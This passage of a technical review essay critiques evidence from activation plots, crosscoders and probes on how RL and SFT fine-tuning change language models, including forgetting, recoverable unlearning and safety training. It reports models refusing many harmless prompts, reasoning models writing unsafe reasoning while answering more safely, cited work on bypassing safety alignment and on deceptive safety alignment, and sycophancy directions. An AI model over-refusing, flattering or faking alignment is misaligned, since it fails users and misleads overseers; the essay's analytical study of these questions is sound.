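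Something similar may have happened to the SFT model with thinking, which scored 2.3% on the same test. In one example from Huan and colleagues, an SFT model was asked to repeat a request word for word and then write a resignation email. It instead deliberated about the instructions, at one point producing 3,120 repetitive tokens, and never wrote the email. If SFT has mainly taught a model to deliberate when it shouldn't, that change might be barely visible in the activations on the prompt.

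### The same test on published models

Huan and colleagues also measured models that other groups had released. Eight SFT models appear in both their table of transfer scores and their table of shifts. The last column below is the loss in average non-reasoning accuracy, calculated from the benchmark scores.

| SFT model | Shift, non-reasoning | Transfer score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO-32B | 7.5 | −6.7 | 3.3 |
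| S1.1-32B | 7.5 | −36.8 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.2 | −3.1 | 0.5 |
| General-Reasoner, SFT | 118.2 | −56.6 | 22.3 |
| S1.1-7B | 205.7 | −166.3 | 25.4 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 726.8 | −24.5 | 22.1 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 5,228.2 | −28.0 | 37.4 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 5,486.2 | −34.6 | 31.3 |

The rank correlation between the shift and the transfer score is only −0.17, which is close to no relationship. It should be strongly negative if bigger shifts meant worse transfer. However, the rank correlation between the shift and the points lost is +0.83. The two results differ because the transfer score divides by the gain in maths. S1.1-7B lost fewer points than OpenThinker2-7B, but its transfer score is nearly five times worse because it gained far less on maths.

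Among these SFT models, those that moved further tended to lose more points. Points lost are the more direct measure of forgetting, so this is some evidence in favour of Huan and colleagues. The evidence is weak because there are only eight models, and six of them come from two base models. LIMO-32B and S1.1-32B share a base and have identical shifts, but one lost five times as many points as the other.

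The relationship between shift and forgetting doesn't carry over to RL. DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL model, has a shift of 1.1 on non-reasoning tasks, yet its accuracy on them fell by 14.4 points, mostly on instruction-following and HaluEval. Its shift was about a seventh of LIMO-32B's, but it lost more than four times as much accuracy.

The published seven-billion-parameter RL and SFT models also started from different base models, so their PCA distances have no common scale. The same problem affects Huan and colleagues' finding that larger models are more stable, which rests partly on S1.1's shift falling from 205.7 at seven billion parameters to 7.5 at 32 billion.

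The shifts range from 0.0 to 5,486. Massive activations might explain the highest values, but this has not been tested. OpenThinker2-7B shifted by 389 units on maths text and 14 times as far on non-reasoning text, so the cause of the extreme values depends on the input. Averaging over layers may also have hidden some movement. Readers could check the code repository named in the paper to see whether the axes came from the base model.

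### Fifty times the learning rate

The controlled experiment trained both models on the same problems the same number of times, but it did not match the size of the updates. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was 0.000001 for RL and 0.00005 for SFT.

The number of updates partly offsets this. SFT went through the 47,000 problems one and a half times in batches of 512, making about 138 updates. RL ran for 140 steps, and if each batch of 512 was split into mini-batches of 128, it made about 560 updates. With Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, each update changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. At a constant learning rate, a weight could therefore move by up to 0.0069 in SFT (138 × 0.00005) and 0.00056 in RL (560 × 0.000001), which makes the SFT limit about 12 times higher.

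A smaller shift is what anyone would expect from smaller updates, whatever the training method. The plots can't separate the two explanations.

These learning rates aren't arbitrary, and RL could well become unstable at the higher one. The experiment fairly compares two recipes that people might use in practice. The RL model also learned more mathematics than either SFT model while moving less, so its small shift doesn't mean that it learned little. But the experiment can't show that SFT would have moved the model further than RL at the same update size.

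The two methods also differ in the source of their training text. SFT on correct answers written by Qwen3-14B-Base itself would show how much of the shift comes from imitation.

### Crosscoders find fewer new features after RL

Results from crosscoders, which learn one set of features for several models at once, support the same conclusion. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) applied SFT and RL to Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, using the same 47,000 problems. They then trained a crosscoder on middle-layer activations from the base, SFT and RL models together. For each feature, they gave each model a score equal to the length of the feature's direction in that model divided by the total length across all three. A feature with equal lengths in all three models scores a third for each, while one found only in the SFT model scores 1 for SFT.

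Many features had high scores for SFT, but far fewer did for RL. Crosscoders for pairs of models showed the same pattern. Most features were shared, but a long tail of features was almost unique to the SFT model. Some of the base model's features also nearly disappeared after SFT. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to the Qwen models.

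These results agree with those of Huan and colleagues without relying on two plotted axes. But they come from the same data and the same pair of learning rates, so they share the main confound. Shi and colleagues write that they can attribute any differences solely to the training method. That claim is too strong, because one method had a learning rate fifty times higher. The crosscoders' training text may also favour SFT features, because half of it was reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, which probably resemble the long solutions the SFT models learned to imitate.

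To follow features through training, Shi and colleagues also trained a separate crosscoder for each of five checkpoints and listed the 50 features most specific to the tuned model. For SFT, the lists overlapped heavily from early on. For RL, they hardly overlapped until near the end, which the researchers describe as continuing change. But they warn that independently trained crosscoders may learn entirely different features. And if RL creates few distinctive features, the top 50 may barely differ from the rest, so random variation could change which features make the list.

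Shi and colleagues also looked for features that cause RL's gains on other tasks. They took the questions from five question-answering benchmarks that the RL model answered correctly and the base model got wrong. They then selected the features that were more active in the RL model on all five benchmarks, which left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Setting the 50 features to zero in the RL version of Qwen3-4B made it fail on 14% to 46% of those questions. Raising them to a fixed high value in the base model made it succeed on 21% to 38%.

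The selection of questions makes these numbers weaker evidence. The RL model starts with every selected question right and the base model with every one wrong, so any change in score must be a drop for the RL model and a gain for the base model. On OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, random guessing would raise the base model's score to about 25%. The gains there were 36 points for Qwen3-4B but only 12.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Gains of 56 points on one science benchmark are harder to explain by guessing. The missing comparison is a test that changes the same number of randomly chosen features by the same amount.

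### Long RL runs can change a model a great deal

In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained to reason make better starting points for embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search and comparison. They compared RL and SFT using measurements in the full activation space. RL made almost no difference to benchmark scores. After identical further training, embedding models built from RL models scored within 0.7 points of those built from their base models on every benchmark. In the one SFT pair, the embedding model built from the SFT model scored 12 points lower than the one built from its base model on a multilingual benchmark, but slightly higher on the two other benchmarks.

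To explain this, Chan and colleagues compared the activations of the original models. CKA, which measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, stayed high after RL and dropped after SFT. A probe trained to recognise news topics in the starting model also transferred better to the RL model than to the SFT model. RL appears to change the model less than SFT on both measures.

RL did rearrange close neighbours, though much less than SFT, and a plot of centroids would not show this change. Chan and colleagues found each token's five nearest neighbours before and after training, then divided the number that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.455 for RL, meaning that about three of the five neighbours stayed the same. For SFT it was 0.052, or about one shared neighbour for every two tokens.

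They also found the rotation that best maps one model's vectors onto the other's, and scored how close that rotation came to matching coordinates one to one. A score of 1 means each coordinate corresponds to a single coordinate in the other model, and a score near 0 means each is spread over many. The scores for RL cover almost the entire range from 0 to 1.

| Starting model and tuned model | Method | Maths reasoning text | General-knowledge questions |
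|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B to SimpleRL-Zoo | RL | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B to Polaris-4B | RL | 0.437 | 0.971 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to Nemotron-Research-Reasoning | Prolonged RL | 0.161 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 0.108 | 0.223 |

The prolonged RL run scored only slightly higher than SFT on maths reasoning text, but the same RL model was much closer to its starting point on general-knowledge questions. A claim that RL "preserves" representations is therefore incomplete without the length of the RL run and the type of text used.

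The pairs in this study don't isolate the training method either, because they are published models that differ in their data and amount of training. In the main comparison, SFT had to turn a maths model into one that writes long chains of reasoning. The RL run started from the resulting model, so it didn't have to make that change.

### What the weights show

Rajani, Gema and colleagues measured the changes in the weights directly in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*. They trained one model separately with RL and SFT on the same maths problems, using similar hyperparameters (training settings). SFT changed the weights more, especially in the MLPs of the middle layers. It improved the model's performance in maths more than RL did, but also reduced its performance on other tasks more.

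This suggests that SFT can make larger updates even without a large difference in settings. It also fits a simpler account in which the amount of change determines both what a model gains and what it loses. Rajani and colleagues froze particular parts of the model during training to test whether changes to those parts caused the damage. The results were inconclusive. Scores improved on a graduate-level science benchmark but fell on others.

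Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, reached a different conclusion about RL that follows SFT. They trained Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Llama's success rate under the changed rules peaked at 17.5% early in SFT, fell to 9.0% by the end and recovered to 15.4% after RL. In this case RL seems to have restored abilities lost during SFT more than it added new ones.

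This experiment used a learning rate of 0.000001 for SFT, the same rate Huan and colleagues used for RL. A low learning rate alone therefore doesn't prevent SFT from harming performance outside its training data. However, the changed rules directly contradict what SFT taught, so this loss is narrower than forgetting how to follow instructions.

Jin and colleagues analyzed the weights with singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a set of directions and the amount by which the matrix stretches each one. The amounts hardly changed during either SFT or RL. The directions rotated, and the curves of rotation angles for the two stages coincided. Taken at face value, this contradicts the idea that RL changes a model less than SFT.

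The angles are suspicious, though. For one MLP matrix, they rise from 25–30 degrees to nearly 90. In Llama-3.2-11B such a matrix has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns. If two matrices of this shape were random and unrelated, the smallest angle θ between the spaces spanned by their columns would satisfy

cos²θ ≈ 4a(1 − a), with a = 4,096/14,336,

which gives about 25 degrees, and the largest would be close to 90. A lightly tuned matrix should be far closer to its starting point than a random one. The matching curves are therefore more likely to reflect a problem with the measurement than equal amounts of change.

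Jin and colleagues also replaced the RL model's directions with those from the SFT model. Llama's success rate under the changed rules fell from 16.2% to 10.6%, which they take as proof that the rotation matters. But if the stretching amounts barely differ, the directions account for almost all of the difference between the two matrices. Replacing them nearly restores the SFT model's weights, and the resulting score is close to that model's 9.0%. The paper is an early draft that still contains to-do notes, so later versions may address these points.

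### A probe result that seems to disagree

Rahman, Gurugubelli and colleagues conclude in *Probing the Origins of Reasoning Performance* that RL "fundamentally restructures" how a model represents reasoning problems, which seems to contradict the claim by Huan and colleagues. Rahman's group trained linear probes on each layer's activations to predict whether the model's answer would be correct, and the probes tended to be more accurate for RL models than for SFT models. When they replaced the output of parts of each model with its average, they found that layers mattered progressively more with depth in RL models but equally in SFT models.

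Both findings can be true. A direction that separates correct from incorrect answers may account for very little of the variance, so RL could strengthen it without moving the centroid much. The probe results also compare RL models with SFT models, so they don't show which of the two departed from the base model. SFT could have weakened a signal that RL left unchanged, and running the same probes on the base models would show whether it did.

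### Comparing the methods at equal update size

None of these studies trains SFT and RL models from the same base to the same total change in the weights. Most of the evidence points towards smaller changes after RL, but it doesn't establish that the training method is the cause. A simple experiment could test this, though it would take a lot of compute. A researcher would run both SFT and RL at several learning rates and save many checkpoints. They would then pair each SFT checkpoint with an RL checkpoint whose weights had moved equally far from the base model, and compare the pair's activation shifts on the same text.

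A second pairing should match the gain in maths accuracy, because a model that learns nothing also keeps its representations intact. If SFT shifts the activations further in both pairings, the training method makes a difference. If the difference disappears when the weight changes are equal in size, the small shifts in the RL plots mostly reflect small updates. Adding SFT on the base model's own correct answers would separate the effect of the training method from the effect of imitating another model.

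## What the plots have shown about forgetting, unlearning and safety training

A model that scores worse after training may have lost knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge but fail to use it. Test scores can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have also examined the model's activations. The same question arises in unlearning, where the goal is to remove knowledge. In safety training, by contrast, researchers use the plots as evidence that a model has learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

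### Lost accuracy without lost knowledge

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* used 200,000 fictional people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. The researchers first trained a randomly initialized model on statements about 100,000 of them. They then trained it to answer questions about the same people (Task 0), and later about 20,000 new people (Task 1). Task 0 added no facts, so the design separates storing a fact from being able to give it as an answer.

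Task 1 ran for 62,500 steps. Within the first 150, accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers fine-tuned checkpoints from throughout training for one pass on half of the Task 0 data, then tested them on the other half. Nobody can work out one invented person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model that had lost the facts would score close to zero. After this fine-tuning, accuracy was near 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and still 96% for the checkpoint from the end of Task 1.

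This is strong evidence that the facts survived. The study also found a similar pattern in LLaMa-2-7B-Chat, a released model that at first refused every harmful request in the test. Fine-tuning on ten examples that encouraged obedience removed almost all the refusals, and fine-tuning on ten examples of refusal restored about 99% of the original refusals. That result is weaker evidence of a surviving ability, because refusing is easy to teach from scratch, and a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get the same score.

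### What the plot adds to the recovery test

The study's plots compare two checkpoints, with one panel per layer. Dashed lines join the earlier and later points for the same attribute of the same person. The horizontal axis is the direction of the mean difference between the two checkpoints' activations, and the vertical axis is the leading principal component of the earlier checkpoint's activations.

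Centroids always move along the horizontal axis because it is drawn along the shift. The vertical movement shows how much of the shift lies along the model's original main direction of variation. If the two axes are 60 degrees apart in the full space, a centroid that moves 10 units horizontally also moves 5 units vertically, while if they are perpendicular, it doesn't move vertically. The study takes a small vertical movement as a sign that the original representation is recoverable.

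| Training period | Vertical movement | Recovered accuracy on Task 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1, steps 100 to 150 | Clear | Near 100% |
| Task 1, step 200 to the end | Clear | 96% at the end |
| Task 1, start to end | Almost none | 96% at the end |

The facts were recoverable whether or not the leading component had moved, so vertical movement in the plot did not reliably show whether they had survived. Representing facts about 100,000 people also takes far more than one direction, so many facts could disappear without any visible change along the leading component. The recovery test supports the conclusion independently of the plot.

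The researchers explain the last row by suggesting that the early and late shifts cancel, because both tasks train the model to answer questions. The panels can't establish this because they skip the first 100 steps and steps 150 to 200. Each panel also appears to take its vertical axis from its own starting checkpoint, so movements in different panels can't be added directly. Plotting all the checkpoints on one pair of axes would test the explanation.

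The study also offers a mathematical reason to expect perpendicular shifts. In a simplified network, each layer adds WX to its input X, and training changes the weights from W to W + E. The key assumption is that WᵀE = 0. The change in what the layer adds is then perpendicular to what it added before:

(WX)ᵀ(EX) = XᵀWᵀEX = 0.

But the layer's output also contains X, and the assumption doesn't limit how the change lines up with X. For example, suppose each vector has two numbers, the first varies more, and W acts only on the second. An update that makes the first number 1% larger satisfies the assumption but moves every vector along the leading component. The formal result for the whole layer is that the shift has only a small projection onto the leading component. This doesn't rule out the example, because under the same assumptions the entire shift is small, so its projection onto any direction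 is small too.

The researchers got better evidence about where the damage starts by keeping the weights of the bottom layers fixed during Task 1. Final accuracy on Task 0 rose from 11% to 44%, and Task 1 accuracy stayed above 99%. This supports their view that changes in the lower layers cause much of the loss, but it leaves a large part unexplained, since the recovery test had reached 96%.

### Unlearning, then retraining

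Xu and colleagues compared a model before unlearning, after unlearning, and after a brief retraining that followed. In the main experiment, they carried out 100 requests in a row to delete scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B. They used gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by making the chosen text less probable. They then retrained the model on the same text, called the forget set.

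The table shows the mean PCA distance on the forget set, where the original model's accuracy was 78.9%.

| Learning rate | Distance after unlearning | Distance after retraining | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 133.2 | 104.6 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.000005 | 11.5 | 1.4 | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| 0.000003 | 9.6 | 2.1 | 16.8% | 80.8% |

Accuracy collapsed at all three learning rates but recovered only at the two lower ones. Xu and colleagues therefore argue that the distance predicts whether a model will recover, but accuracy after unlearning does not. A large distance before retraining predicted that the model would not recover.

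### Does distance predict recovery better than the learning rate does?

In that table, the learning rate and the distance give exactly the same predictions. Testing whether the distance adds anything requires cases where their predictions differ, and the paper's appendix contains some. Xu and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared it with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the forget set as text the model should disfavour. The rows below are in order of distance.

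| Method | Learning rate | Distance after unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.000003 | 0.31 | 71.9% | 77.2% |
| NPO | 0.000005 | 0.49 | 70.3% | 80.1% |
| NPO | 0.00006 | 1.26 | 20.6% | 43.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000003 | 1.79 | 0.1% | 73.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000005 | 2.56 | 0.0% | 77.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00006 | 33.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% |

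Four of these models recovered to above 70%. The learning rate separates them from the other two, but no cut-off in distance does. Distance does correctly identify which of the two models trained at the high rate had the more lasting damage, which the learning rate can't do because it was high for both.

Accuracy before retraining identifies the same model, and it also tracked recovery in other tests. Xu and colleagues tested four more unlearning methods at three learning rates. At the highest rate, the distances after unlearning ranged from 24.7 to 45.7, and the methods with larger distances recovered less, from 61.3% down to 41.2%. Ranking the methods by accuracy before retraining, which ranged from 7.9% down to 1.6%, gave the same order. At the lowest rate, accuracy ranked all four correctly, while distance swapped two that were nearly tied.

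The distance adds the most information once accuracy has reached zero. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent at the two higher learning rates left accuracy at 0.0%, but the distances were 2.56 and 33.85, and only the model with the smaller distance recovered. Whoever trained the models would know the learning rates, but an outside auditor with both sets of weights might not, so a large distance would be a useful warning to the auditor.

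An auditor would need a separate scale for each model, however, because Qwen3-14B recovered to 77.0% from a distance of 40.4, further than Llama-3-8B-Instruct had moved when it failed to recover.

### What came back

Recovery also depends on the retraining data. Xu and colleagues applied unlearning to Yi-6B at a learning rate of 0.000006, which left it with an accuracy of zero and a distance of 31.7. They then retrained this same model on different texts, and its recovery ranged from almost none to nearly complete. Retraining on 10% of the forget set raised accuracy to 67.3%, while the same amount of other text restored almost none. Ten times as much other text raised accuracy to 75.9% when it was text the model was supposed to keep, and to 65.7% when it was unrelated.

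The results from retraining on other text are more revealing, because a model can't relearn particular abstracts from text that doesn't contain them, whereas retraining on the forget set could teach the material again.

Even so, much of what retraining restored was probably general ability. At a learning rate of 0.000005, gradient ascent also cut accuracy on commonsense questions from 73.1% to 19.6% and on school mathematics from 39.6% to zero. Brief retraining brought them back to 70.2% and 39.9%. The activations had moved almost as far on text the model was meant to keep (8.8) as on the forget set (11.5). The recovery shows that this general damage was shallow, but it is weaker evidence of whether the model still held the specific texts.

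Xu and colleagues produced more targeted forgetting with a method that updates only the most influential weights. On Yi-6B, the distance was 26.0 on the forget set and 8.4 on the text to keep. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The word "seemingly" is justified, because unrelated data was the weakest of the three sources in the earlier comparison, and retraining on part of the forget set would be a harder test.

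### Harmful and harmless prompts

Plots of safety training usually show one point per prompt, coloured by whether the prompt is harmful. Researchers draw them before and after alignment training, which here means training a model to refuse harmful requests and help with the rest. They interpret a wide gap between the colours as a sign that the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

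A plot made after training may show a gap between harmful and harmless prompts that was already there before. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a single neuron already separated the two kinds of prompts in four Qwen3 models that had not yet had alignment training. A claim that training produced the gap therefore needs a plot from before training, with the same prompts and axes.

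Both panels come from *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* by Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu (2026). They studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and a weakness that appears when a request follows misleading conversation. To address this, they trained the models further on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They added misleading conversations to half of these examples but kept the proper response as the target.

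The plots use PCA on the final layer's activations at the last token of each prompt. In the released models, adding the misleading conversation moved the activations for harmful and harmless prompts towards a shared region. After RL training, adding it moved the two groups in more nearly parallel directions, and they stayed further apart.

Zhou and colleagues drew the arrows on these plots by hand, although an exact calculation is easy. If the gap vector runs from the harmless centroid to the harmful one, then

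new gap = old gap + (shift of harmful prompts − shift of harmless prompts).

The gap between the harmless and harmful centroids changes only if the two centroids shift differently. Suppose the harmless centroid starts at (0, 0) and the harmful one at (10, 0), so the gap is 10 units. If both move by (0, 20), the gap stays at 10. If the harmful one moves by (−8, 20) instead, the gap shrinks to 2, even though the arrows showing the shifts are only 22 degrees apart. Arrows that look "largely aligned" can therefore occur with either a collapsed gap or an unchanged one, so the researcher should report the gap itself, measured in the full space.

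To check that the convergence wasn't a product of the projection, Zhou and colleagues measured cosine similarity at every layer. In all the models, harmful and harmless prompts became more similar when the misleading conversation preceded them. But the conversation adds a shared component to the vectors of both kinds of prompt, and this could raise the cosine by itself. They also report that linear probes separated the two groups less well, which is better evidence because a shared component doesn't stop a probe from separating them.

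### From separation to safer behaviour

The training changed behaviour. The table gives results for three released models derived from DeepSeek-R1, tested with misleading conversations in the prompt before and after the RL version of the training.

| Model | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| DSLLaMA3-8B | 36.8% → 99.3% | 89.0% → 85.4% |
| DSQwen3-8B | 11.0% → 97.5% | 23.4% → 83.8% |
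| DSQwen2-14B | 6.5% → 99.8% | 60.8% → 86.8% |

It is less clear that better separation caused the improvement. A good control would be a model given the same RL training without the added conversations. That training alone raised DSQwen3-8B's rate of safe answers to 88.8%, but the model still refused most harmless prompts. If its harmful and harmless prompts were as far apart on the plot as the fully trained model's, separation couldn't explain the difference in refusals.

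Zhou and colleagues describe harmful and harmless prompts as well separated when no misleading conversation precedes them. Under those conditions, the released models DSLLaMA3-8B and DSQwen2-14B still answered 41% and 50% of harmful prompts unsafely. A third released model, DSQwen3-8B, answered only 1% unsafely, but it refused 50% of the harmless prompts in a test of unnecessary refusals. If the description holds for all three models, a model can show a clear gap between the two kinds of prompt and still refuse too few harmful prompts or too many harmless ones.

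The gap may reflect what the prompts are about. Harmful prompts mention weapons and fraud more often than harmless ones, and a model can represent those topics without using them to decide whether to refuse. The gap may also reflect wording, especially if the two sets come from different collections. One set might consist of commands and the other of questions, or one might contain longer sentences. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts help with both problems. For example, "How do I kill a process on my computer?" is harmless but shares its wording with a violent request.

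A stronger test sorts the prompts by the model's response as well as by their content, which gives four groups: harmful prompts the model refused, harmful prompts it answered, harmless prompts it refused, and harmless prompts it answered. If the plotted direction is related to refusal, the refused prompts should lie together whatever their content, but if it only reflects topic, the harmful prompts should lie together whether or not the model refused them. The test doesn't work on a model that refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless one, because two of the groups are empty. DSQwen3-8B would be a good subject because it refuses many prompts unnecessarily.

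*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) projects the activations of models that process both images and text onto a plane defined by harmful and harmless reference prompts. Before fine-tuning, harmful requests to locate something in an image lay closer to the harmless references than equivalent harmful questions about the image did. After fine-tuning, both kinds of harmful request moved towards the harmful references, while harmless control prompts stayed near the harmless ones.

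The harmless controls make this a better design than a plot of harmful prompts alone, because they would also have moved if the model had started to treat every prompt as dangerous. The study associates the two ends of the plane with refusing and complying. But the references differ in content, so a movement towards the harmful end could mean that the model now detects the harmful content in the request, which may be necessary for refusal but doesn't guarantee it.

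In reasoning models, recognition and response can also diverge between the prompt and the answer. DSLLaMA3-8B wrote unsafe reasoning for 85% of ordinary harmful prompts but gave an unsafe final answer to only 41%. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) records the final layer's activations for 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts just before the reasoning starts and again just before the answer, then fits one PCA to all four groups.

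At the second point, the model has already read its own reasoning, so a before-and-after comparison needs the same reasoning text for both models.

To show that the model uses the separation, a researcher has to intervene along the direction between the groups. The researcher should then count refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, because counting only refusals of harmful prompts would be misleading. When Zhou and colleagues trained DSQwen3-8B on harmful prompts alone, it gave safe answers to 100% of harmful prompts but refused 79% of harmless ones.

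### Persona directions

Persona plots apply the same method to traits of character, such as sycophancy. The researcher averages the activation vectors for prompts that call for the trait and subtracts the average for matched prompts that don't. The difference is the persona direction v. An activation vector h then gets the score

v·(h − m)/|v|,

where m is a fixed mean. Scores before and after training show whether the gap between the two kinds of prompt has changed. The matched recordings in *LLM Persona Unlearning* suit this comparison.

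A smaller gap doesn't prove that training removed the trait. Suppose the two groups are 8 units apart along v in the base model. After training, they are 1 unit apart along v and 8 units apart along a new, perpendicular direction. The gap in scores has fallen by 88%, but the centroids are still about 8.1 units apart. Recomputing the persona direction from the tuned model's activations would reveal the change in direction.

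The prompts in that study end before the answer begins, so the scores measure how the model processes a request for the trait. A prompt that asks for flattery differs in content from its counterpart, so the model's activations would differ even if it never flattered anyone. Neutral questions avoid this problem. If training has made a model more sycophantic, its scores on these questions should rise, and the questions with the highest scores should get the most flattering answers.

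Researchers can also map many characters by averaging the activations for each one, running PCA on the averages, and plotting the model's ordinary assistant behaviour among them. The axes depend on which characters are chosen. If half the characters are villains, PC1 will probably separate villains from the rest, and any movement of the assistant along it will look like a moral change. With a set of scientists and poets, the same movement might look like a change in style. Repeating the analysis with a second, independently chosen set would show whether the interpretation depends on the first.
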